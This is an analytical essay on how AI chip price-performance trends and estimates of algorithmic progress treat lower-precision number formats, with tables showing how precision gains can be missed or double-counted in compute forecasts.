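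Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also checked FP16. Only 91 processors had both a price and an FP16 speed, and the doubling time was 2.3 years, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. This was not significantly different from the FP32 result, so they used FP32, for which they had much more data. Bergal (2019) had earlier found a large difference between formats. Price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 in FP16, and every 1.8 in FP16 with fused multiply-add, an instruction that does a multiplication and an addition together. These are growth rates of 17, 26 and 47 per cent a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the fastest rate was unreliable because it rested on nine data points.

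Hobbhahn later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and narrower formats, and that the pair had known this at the time. In Hobbhahn's revised view, effective computing power had probably grown faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor density doubles every two years.

Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up shows how FP32 can mislead a buyer. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, has the best FP32 price-performance of the chips covered, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offers about ten times as many operations per dollar in INT4 because it has tensor cores that FP32 figures leave out. The follow-up still gives its price-performance trend in FP32, with a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine learning chips, but lists FP32's bias against specialized chips as a caveat.

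Epoch AI's next estimate, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), covers leading data-centre chips and includes the price of the rest of the server. Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, NVIDIA's eight-processor server, by eight and adjusted it for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch AI's growth in performance per dollar as 30 per cent a year in both FP16 and FP32.

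FP16 and FP32 can share a growth rate because of how Epoch AI sorts its data. It keeps FP16 on ordinary cores and FP16 on tensor cores in separate series, so the A100 appears once at 78 trillion operations per second and again at 312. On ordinary cores, FP16 has usually been between one and four times as fast as FP32, so the two have grown roughly in parallel, at about 36 per cent a year. The big jump came from moving work to tensor cores, and neither FP16 series' growth rate includes it.

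Our World in Data, a research publication that charts long-run trends, also uses FP32. Its *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) divides each processor's peak FP32 speed by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. The data come from Epoch AI and cover processors that developers used to train models with over a billion parameters or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. In 2025 Our World in Data explained that FP32 ensures consistent comparisons across hardware. It also warns on the page that real training uses faster, lower-precision formats. At Epoch AI's 2026 prices, the GB300 would appear below the H100 on this chart, even with the H100 at its higher 2023 price. Yet most buyers moved to Blackwell chips such as the GB300 because they expected them to do more work per dollar.

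### Combining ordinary and tensor cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre processors released between 2007 and 2025. They argue that tensor cores and ordinary cores belong in one series because the two compete for the same space on the chip. Their series uses the speed of the tensor cores for chips that have them and the speed of the ordinary cores for older chips. For chips without native FP16, they use the FP32 speed. On this measure, operations per dollar rise by 41 per cent a year in FP16 and 31 per cent in FP32. If workloads could always use sparsity, the rates would be 50 and 40 per cent.

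This choice includes the whole gain from tensor cores in the hardware trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that native FP16 support and then tensor cores raised FP16 speed by roughly a factor of ten. A tenfold gain over 18 years is about 14 per cent a year, so a good part of the 41 per cent comes from a one-time change. Projections of hardware progress into the 2030s should probably use a lower rate.

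"FP32" also means something different in their series, where it stands for TF32 from the A100 onwards. As a result, the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at "FP32" in their series, but 1.2 times as fast in the Our World in Data series.

Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4 because speed usually doubles when bit width halves, so trends in those formats would follow from the FP16 trend. They note one exception, the B300, whose FP4 speed is 3.1 times its FP8 speed. Rubin, which came out after their data ended, is another. The doubling rule worked well for the A100, H100 and first Blackwell chips but is getting less reliable.

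Baily and colleagues used a large public database of graphics cards of all kinds and found that the price of computing, measured in FP32 and excluding tensor cores, fell by about 24 per cent a year. A 24 per cent fall in the price of an operation equals a 32 per cent rise in operations per dollar, since 1 / 0.76 is about 1.32. But the components they report, 23 per cent growth in speed and a 1 per cent fall in price, combine to a rise of only 24 per cent. Both figures are much closer to the other FP32 estimates than to the FP16 rate of 41 per cent.

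Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for a few users at a time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8 per cent a year, doubling about every nine years. A trend in operations per dollar, in any number format, therefore overstates how fast hardware has improved for this kind of work.

### Huang's law and mixed formats

The fastest published rates of improvement come from comparing chips in their fastest number formats. The version of Huang's law that NVIDIA presented in 2024, named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, runs from 19 trillion FP16 operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second on the B200 in 2024. This is a gain of about 1,000-fold in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate as 138 per cent a year. The law describes speed, not price, so the gain per dollar would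 be lower.

On a logarithmic scale, most of the thousandfold gain remains when chips are compared in the same number format. In dense FP16 the B200 reaches 2,250 trillion operations per second, 118 times the P100, which is about 82 per cent a year. The other factor of nine comes from four-bit arithmetic and from counting operations that the chip skips. Del Sozzo and colleagues call this mixing of formats questionable for describing past trends and "certainly incorrect" for forecasting, because bit widths cannot keep falling. The objection to forecasting is hard to dispute, since a chip that went from 16 bits to 4 can halve its bit width only twice more before it reaches a single bit.

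The first point is more debatable. A developer who trained in FP16 on P100s and now trains in NVFP4 on Blackwell chips did get faster arithmetic from the new format. But the realized speedups from four-bit training are well below the fourfold peak gain, and they depend on new training methods, whose contribution the law counts as a hardware gain.

### Epoch AI's series in bit-operations

In 2026 Epoch AI switched to bit-operations per dollar. It estimates how many chips of each type companies bought in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, adds up their total processing performance (TPP) and divides by total spending in constant 2025 dollars. This measures what the average dollar bought, so a new chip affects the trend only as buyers switch to it. The data cover 24 types of chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2.

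A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's fitted growth rate is 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. In nominal dollars the rate is 45 per cent. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, uses 49 per cent as the headline figure for chip performance per dollar.

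Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Because the data cover so few hardware generations, the average growth rate depends heavily on where the series starts and ends.

Part of the growth comes from the GB300's extra four-bit circuits. The chip accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI counts it at 60,000 bit-operations, its NVFP4 value. If it is counted at 40,000, its value in FP8 and FP16, refitting Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives growth of about 40 per cent a year instead of 49. The lower rate is still within the estimate's statistical uncertainty. The effect will probably grow as Rubin chips sell, because their TPP is more than twice their FP16 value.

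The choice of price matters at least as much as the choice of precision. Google and Amazon do not pay NVIDIA's margins on the chips they design, so Epoch AI values those chips at roughly their procurement cost. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100, and Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as many. Epoch AI notes that both chips look better this way than they would at the price an outside customer would pay. A shift in spending towards in-house chips would therefore look like hardware progress, although it is mostly a change in who earns the profit.

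The published rates, with their units, are as follows.

| Source | Unit | Coverage | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 | 470 processors, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP16 | 91 processors | 35% | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 | 33 machine learning chips | 39% | 2.1 |
| Rahman, 2024 | FP16 and FP32 | Data-centre chips with their servers | 30% | 2.6 |
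| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | FP32, including TF32 | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | FP16, including tensor cores | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Bit-operations | Chips bought in 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |

Epoch AI's headline estimate of annual price-performance growth rose from 30 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, but this is weak evidence that hardware progress sped up. The unit of performance, the period, the inflation index, the weighting by sales and the treatment of server costs all changed between the two estimates. Units are best compared within one study, where everything else stays the same. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, annual growth is ten percentage points higher in FP16 than in FP32.

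All of these series use peak speeds. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents through long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure combines chip sales with an index of measured inference performance, so it can include gains from memory, software and 4-bit formats that a count of 8-bit operations leaves out. The 1.8-fold difference between the two figures mixes gains from hardware and methods, which peak speeds can't separate.

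### Quality-adjusted price indices

Economists have a standard tool for products that improve while their price changes. A hedonic index regresses the price of each model on its characteristics and on the date of sale:

log price = a + b₁ × log(characteristic 1) + b₂ × log(characteristic 2) + … + date effect

The date effect is the change in price that the characteristics don't explain, so it estimates how much cheaper a chip of fixed quality has become. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) built a price index of this kind for Intel's desktop processors. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reconstructed their model, their preferred version shows prices falling by 42 per cent a year between 2009 and 2013.

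The simpler alternative is a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, reports that the official matched-model index for microprocessors understated the fall in prices once the listed prices of existing chips stopped changing. AI chips would have the same problem. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's price after inflation fell by about 20 per cent between early 2023 and the end of 2025. An index based on it would show the price of computing falling by 8 per cent a year and would miss the gain from buying a GB300 instead.

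There seems to be no official quality-adjusted price index for AI chips. The nearest indices cover related products. *The Price of Intelligence* mentions hedonic indices for Amazon's cloud computing services and work by Sawyer and O'Bryan (2023) at the Bureau of Labor Statistics on cloud prices in general. It also cites an OECD indicator for AI models, in which quality-adjusted prices fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data for the cost of computing and Korean export prices as a proxy for the cost of memory.

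A hedonic index for AI chips could include FP16, FP8 and FP4 speeds as separate characteristics. The regression would then estimate the value of each format from the prices buyers pay, whereas TPP assumes the relative values. But on the A100, the H100 and the first Blackwell chips, 8-bit speed is exactly twice 16-bit speed, so the regression could not separate their effects on price. Rubin departs from this ratio, and the GB300 departs from the similar one between 8-bit and 4-bit speed, but two chips are far too few to estimate the weights.

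A price index could avoid the question of formats by using benchmark results to measure quality, as Byrne, Oliner and Sichel did, because a benchmark measures how fast a chip completes a whole task. But a benchmark for AI chips also measures the software. If NVIDIA's engineers rewrote a benchmark program from FP8 to NVFP4, a GB300's score would rise without any change to the chip, and the index would record this as a fall in the price of hardware.

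## What estimates of algorithmic progress count

No specification sheet lists algorithmic progress, so researchers infer it from what models achieve and what they cost. Most estimates compare the number of operations that different models needed to reach the same performance. These estimates exclude gains from lower precision, because an operation counts the same in every number format. Estimates based on prices include those gains but don't list them separately. Developers' own figures include them if measured in dollars but not if measured in operations.

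### Operations to reach a fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image in the forward pass. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, and (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) is 44. The number of operations needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

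Hernandez and Brown counted operations because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication, usually limited their own experiments. The count leaves out gains from lower precision, and they give this as one reason their 44-fold estimate may be too low.

Other choices can change the result by as much as a new number format would. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer models' learning-rate schedules, which often raised those models' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

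Hernandez and Brown then combined the gains from algorithms and hardware. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more operations in 2018 than in 2012, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient by then, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. To split the 300,000-fold increase between better chips and bigger budgets, they assumed that chips improved at the rate of Moore's law. If moving to FP16 gave developers more operations per dollar than that, the total is still right, but Hernandez and Brown attributed the extra operations to higher spending.

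Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers instead of retraining them. The model predicts accuracy from training compute, the amount of data and the year of publication. The effect of the year, converted into compute, is their estimate of algorithmic progress. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The halving time in their model depends heavily on the accuracy chosen, falling from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.7 months at 88 per cent.

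Number formats can affect this estimate through the compute figures, which come from either operation counts or training time and peak speed. For the second method, Erdil and Besiroglu often assume a utilization of 0.3.

Suppose a model takes 30 days to train on one V100 in FP32 and 10 days in FP16. Both runs use the same number of operations, but the second method can give three different answers.

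| Run | Peak speed used in the formula | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, 30 days | 15.7 trillion per second (FP32) | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| FP16, 10 days | 15.7 trillion per second (FP32) | 0.4 × 10^19 |
| FP16, 10 days | 125 trillion per second (FP16) | 3.2 × 10^19 |

An analyst who always uses the FP32 peak would conclude that the FP16 run needed a third of the operations, and would count the speedup as algorithmic progress. Using the FP16 peak would make the run appear to need more operations, because it was only three times as fast on a chip whose peak is eight times as high in FP16. Erdil and Besiroglu derived most of their figures from the architecture, the data and the number of passes, so the error in their estimate is probably small.

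They also argue that their method captures better software for existing hardware, such as faster versions of NVIDIA's libraries, and that Hernandez and Brown's may not. This seems right only for models whose compute they inferred from chip time. A faster library does the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change a count of operations.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's point that some algorithmic improvements help on any computer while others adapt a method to new hardware. Newer architectures rely heavily on large matrix multiplications, which chips can do in parallel at close to their peak speed. A count of operations leaves out this benefit too, so low precision is only one of several joint gains missing from it.

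### Language models and the 6ND formula

The most widely used estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the effective size of a model grows with the year of publication:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

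N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods raise the effective values of N and D. Since training takes about 6ND operations, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the preferred fit, it doubles every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or grows about 2.7-fold a year.

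Switching to FP8 leaves 6ND unchanged, because neither N nor D depends on the number of bits. The method of Ho and colleagues would count the slightly higher loss but not the speedup.

The developer may spend the saving on more training data. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in BF16 takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations. With Puro-2B's 1.36-fold speedup, an FP8 run at the same cost could use 1.36 trillion tokens and 6.5 × 10^22 operations, and would reach a lower loss. Ho and colleagues' method attributes this improvement to the additional compute. The precision gain then counts as physical compute, which is consistent as long as the hardware factor uses the chip's FP8 speed.

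Ho and colleagues describe algorithmic progress more broadly than they measure it. Their introduction lists software frameworks among the sources of progress and names FlashAttention as a specific innovation. FlashAttention computes the same attention scores as the standard method while moving less data through memory, so it saves time but not operations. The 2025 paper described below, which re-tested many of these innovations, makes the same point.

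FlashAttention could still affect the estimate indirectly. Faster attention makes it practical to train on longer passages, and a model that sees more context predicts the next word better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Lower precision may have a similar effect, because it frees memory that developers can use for longer passages.

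The uncounted gain from lower precision is small compared with the total gain and its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues' trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain. Even if lower precision made training four times cheaper over that period, it would add only 14 per cent to the total on a logarithmic scale. The confidence interval for the doubling time corresponds to a gain of between about 190-fold and 17-million-fold over the nine years.

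### Re-implementing old methods

Ho and colleagues' estimate is statistical, so it doesn't show which innovations produced the gain. To investigate this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how many operations each version needed to reach the same loss.

In one study, most innovations cut the number of operations by less than a factor of two. The individual savings multiply to 21.7, but all the innovations together cut operations by only a factor of 7.9, because several fix overlapping problems. A joint gain from a chip and a method exceeds the product of their individual savings, because each alone may save almost nothing.

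Some innovations help more in larger runs. The most important is the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale they use for 2023, they estimate that the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Better rules for dividing compute between model size and data contribute a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

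This is 6.5 times less than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in their extrapolation. Low precision can't explain the gap because both totals count operations. Gundlach and colleagues also report an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the 22,000 is about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute.

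The omitted precision gain matters more for small models. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold gain from lower precision would be almost half as large as that 20-fold improvement. A university laboratory that trains small models may therefore owe much of its progress to lower-precision arithmetic.

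Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate also depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero. They conclude that algorithmic progress has several dimensions, including stability and cost of deployment, and that operation counts capture only part of it.

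### Operations to reach a given capability

Loss on a text collection measures only how well a model predicts text. Developers now improve their models a lot after this stage, for example by training them to reason at length, and Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate deliberately leaves those improvements out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a broader measure. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the formula

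score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The capabilities of two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

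With capability measured on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They describe this rate as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. It is probably higher partly because benchmark scores include the gains from later training stages. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute.

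This measure also does not account for number format, but it depends on training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate. If they still assume BF16 speeds after developers have switched to FP8, algorithmic progress looks up to twice as large as it was. This would be a one-time error, so its effect on the yearly rate would shrink as the series got longer.

### Residuals from prices

A price reflects everything that makes a model cheaper to run, including lower precision. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) uses prices to estimate algorithmic progress in inference. It uses old copies of the Artificial Analysis website to find the lowest prices per token listed for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. It takes the models' benchmark scores, and the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark, from Epoch AI. Price times tokens gives the cost of running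 the whole benchmark, so a model that reasons at length looks expensive even if its tokens are cheap.

They then fitted this regression:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main version of the regression uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

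Some of the fall in prices came from companies cutting their profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the regression for open-weight models, which any company can host and which should sell for close to what they cost to run. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold for mathematics. Dividing these rates by the fall in hardware prices left about threefold a year for both, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

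These estimates define algorithmic progress as a fall in the number of operations needed for a task. But the residual also includes efficiency gains that don't change the number of operations, such as those from quantization, larger batches and higher utilization.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample includes all open-weight models, not just those that improved on earlier ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many of the added models were built for purposes that a single benchmark doesn't measure.

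The paper supports the threefold figure with an experimental study, *Intelligence per watt*, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. That gain took place between 2023 and 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year, so the two estimates agree less well than the paper suggests.

#### Recomputing the hardware adjustment

Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware trend from Rahman's estimate for Epoch AI. They read it as a 30 per cent yearly fall in cost, so they multiply the price trend by 0.7. But Rahman's title says that performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much, the cost of the same computation falls by 1 − 1/1.3, or 23 per cent, so they should have divided by 1.3.

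The table shows the residual recomputed for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 4.60-fold a year. The last two rows use the growth in price-performance from the H100 to the GB300, measured in two extreme units.

| Hardware trend | Yearly gain in hardware | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| Rahman's rate, applied correctly | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| Bit-operations per dollar | 1.49 | 3.1 |
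| FP32 operations per dollar | 0.97 | 4.7 |
| Operations per dollar in the fastest format | 1.90 | 2.4 |

The first three residuals differ by at most 15 per cent. The published 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so correcting the error or switching to bit-operations matters little compared with the noise in the price data. The choice between the extreme units matters more, since the residual in FP32 is twice that in the fastest format. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is almost half as wide as the confidence interval.

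All five rows describe what a buyer of new chips gets. A company that hosts open models may still use chips it bought two years ago, and its costs then fall more slowly than the hardware trend. In that case the true residual is higher than the table shows.

#### Which precision the cheapest host used

The prices in this data set come from the cheapest host of each model, but the scores come from Epoch AI's tests, which may have used a different host. The cheapest host is also the most likely to have quantized the model, so the low price may be for a slightly worse version than the one Epoch AI tested.

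Gundlach and colleagues also treat each price change as a new data point. If a host quantizes a model and cuts its price, the model enters the regression again with its old score.

Leaving out the lost accuracy probably makes little difference. In the paper's fit, one percentage point on GPQA Diamond goes with a price difference of roughly 15 per cent for models that score around 50 per cent. Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit weights lowered a large Llama model's score on a set of difficult tests by about one point. If the cheapest hosts all switched from FP8 to 4-bit weights during the 19 months of data, leaving out the lost point would raise the measured yearly gain by about 9 per cent.

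The saving itself could matter more. Moving from FP8 to four-bit weights can at most halve the cost of memory-bound work. A twofold saving spread over 19 months is a factor of 1.55 a year, which would leave about 2.1-fold a year of the threefold residual for everything else. The factor of 1.55 is an upper limit, since some hosts probably used four bits from the start and others never switched.

Hardware gains and lower precision could explain a much larger share of the price decline for weaker models. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped all models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Hardware gains of 1.3-fold a year and a switch to four-bit precision could together account for the entire fall in the lowest band, but only a fifth of the fall in the highest, measured on a logarithmic scale.

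#### Using today's prices for old models

An earlier forum post by most of the same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, removed hardware gains differently. It used the current price of every model, including old ones. Hosts run all of them on current hardware, so the team didn't need to divide by a hardware trend. They estimated a gain of 3 to 10 times a year. The lower end comes from a regression like the later one, and the higher end from tracking the cheapest open model within each band of scores.

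The forum post counts quantization as an algorithmic innovation, even though it doesn't strictly save operations. But much of its effect cancels out in a comparison of current prices. If a host serves both a 2023 model and a 2025 model with 4-bit weights, quantization lowers both prices by about the same factor, so it has little effect on the trend between them. The method captures quantization only if hosts serve newer models in fewer bits than older ones, for example because developers trained the newer models to work in four bits.

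*The Price of Progress* uses the prices that hosts charged at the time, so its trend includes the effect of a switch to four bits during the period. Largely the same researchers produced both estimates and called both algorithmic progress, but the two methods treat the same precision gain differently.

### Developers' own figures

Developers can measure algorithmic gains directly by training the same model with and without an innovation. In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such a gain a compute multiplier. In his example, an innovation with a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He counts both changes to the model's architecture and more efficient ways of running it on a chip, and notes that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

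Amodei guessed that such gains add up to about fourfold a year. He compared this with the 1.68-fold a year that his team at OpenAI published in 2020 (Hernandez and Brown), and noted that the older figure leaves out hardware and how efficiently software uses it. His own figure therefore seems to include at least some of both, but he doesn't say how much.

Whether an innovation counts as progress can depend on whether compute is measured in dollars or operations. Luo and colleagues' FP8 training has a compute multiplier of 1.34 in dollars on the same chips but 0.98 in operations, so a company that measured compute in operations would record FP8 as a slight loss of efficiency.

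Anthropic has since published some figures in operations. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified that this includes post-training. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and he released the company's pretraining loss over time, a month after OpenAI released its own. Both companies are considering limits on loss to slow development if safety work falls behind.

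A curve of loss over time combines more compute, better data and better methods, so it isn't enough by itself to calculate a compute multiplier. Low precision would barely affect the curve, since current four-bit recipes raise the loss by less than 2 per cent.

The limit of 10^26 operations also does not depend on the number format, although the format affects how long the operations take. At 40 per cent of peak speed in BF16, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to do that many operations. With the speedup that Luo and colleagues measured for FP8, the same chips would need about ten weeks. Since Kaplan measures compute in operations, the algorithmic progress he describes does not include this saving in time.

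Kaplan also writes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. A wrong guess about the number format is one of many possible reasons. If outside estimates were too high by the same factor every year, the error would not change the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If the overestimates have grown as developers published less, the sixfold estimate from the combined benchmark scale is too low.

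### How each estimate treats a precision gain

| Estimate | Measure | Gain per year | Treatment of a precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Operations to reach AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | Left out, as they state |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Operations for a given accuracy on images | 2.5 | Left out, except where they inferred compute from chip time |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6ND for a given loss on text | 2.7 | Left out |
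| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Operations for a given loss, from experiments and extrapolation | 2.1 | Left out |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | about 6 | Left out, except through errors in estimated compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues, forum post | Current price for a given score | 3 to 10 | Included only if hosts serve newer models in fewer bits |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Past price for a given score, divided by a hardware trend | about 3 | Included, apart from any part already in the hardware trend |
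| Amodei, 2025 | Dollars for a given score | about 4 | Included |
| Kaplan, 2026 | Operations used in training | – | Left out |

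## How precision gains are counted twice or missed

Forecasters estimate effective compute by multiplying a hardware trend by an estimate of algorithmic progress, and they often take the two from different studies. Because studies treat number formats differently, the product can include a precision gain once, twice or not at all.

### Six ways to multiply one saving

Suppose a new chip has the same price and FP16 speed as the old one but adds FP8 circuits with twice that peak speed. Engineers adapt the training software until FP8 works, and the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 1.3. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* (2026) reports a real speedup of this size. Training Meta's Llama 4 Scout on Blackwell chips was 30.2 per cent faster in FP8 than in BF16, although the peak speed doubles. In a separate run of 3,000 steps, the two formats had almost identical loss curves.

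The new chip's measured gain depends on the metric. It performs no more FP16 operations or bit-operations per dollar than the old chip, but twice as many operations per dollar when each chip runs in its fastest format. When timed on the developer's own workload, it performs 1.3 times as many operations per dollar.

The algorithmic factor could be 1, from an operation count that shows no gain, or 1.3, from the developer's compute multiplier measured in dollars. The table multiplies each hardware factor by each algorithmic factor. The correct product is always 1.3.

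| Hardware measure | Hardware factor | Times operation count (1.0) | Times developer's multiplier (1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 operations or bit-operations per dollar | 1.0 | 1.0 (missed) | 1.3 (right) |
| Operations per dollar in the fastest format | 2.0 | 2.0 (counted once, at peak) | 2.6 (counted twice) |
| Realized operations per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 (right) | 1.69 (counted twice) |

Many forecasts probably fall in the top left cell. Ho and colleagues estimated from operation counts that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Epoch AI's older hardware trend of 30 per cent a year is based on FP16 and FP32 speeds. Multiplying the two leaves out any saving from FP8 training.

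Combining an operation count with the peak speed of the fastest format counts the precision gain once, but at its peak value, so the result is about 1.5 times the correct value. Correcting for utilization fixes this. In the earlier example, utilization fell from 40 per cent of the FP16 peak to 26 per cent of the FP8 peak, a factor of 0.65, which reduces the gain from 2.0 to 1.3.

A peak figure can also include a gain that a developer never gets. By Epoch AI's prices, NVIDIA's GB300 delivers 1.32 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB200. The GB300 costs about 13 per cent more and is no faster in FP8 or FP16, so the whole improvement comes from its faster four-bit circuits. A forecast in bit-operations would include this gain, but a developer who trains in FP8 would get 12 per cent fewer operations per dollar from the newer chip.

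### When a residual is safe

A residual estimate is the total fall in cost divided by a trend, so precision gains are counted exactly once if the forecaster multiplies the estimate by the same trend. In the example, dividing 1.3 by the FP16 trend leaves 1.3, and dividing it by the fastest-format trend leaves 0.65.

| Trend the analyst divided by | Residual | Times FP16 trend (1.0) | Times fastest-format trend (2.0) |
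|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Fastest format | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |

The residual of 0.65 comes from utilization falling by the same factor, although it looks as if algorithms became a third worse. It causes no error when multiplied by the hardware factor of 2.0 used to calculate it. Quoted alone or multiplied by an FP16 trend, it wrongly implies that training became more expensive in a year when it became cheaper.

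Mixing trends has a smaller effect on real data. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices for GPQA Diamond, and dividing the price trend by the FP16 trend leaves a residual of 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that residual by the trend in bit-operations, 1.49, gives a total of 5.3-fold a year, which is 15 per cent too high. Multiplying it instead by the fastest-format trend from the H100 to the GB300, 1.90, gives 6.7-fold, which is 46 per cent too high, and that error would compound every year.

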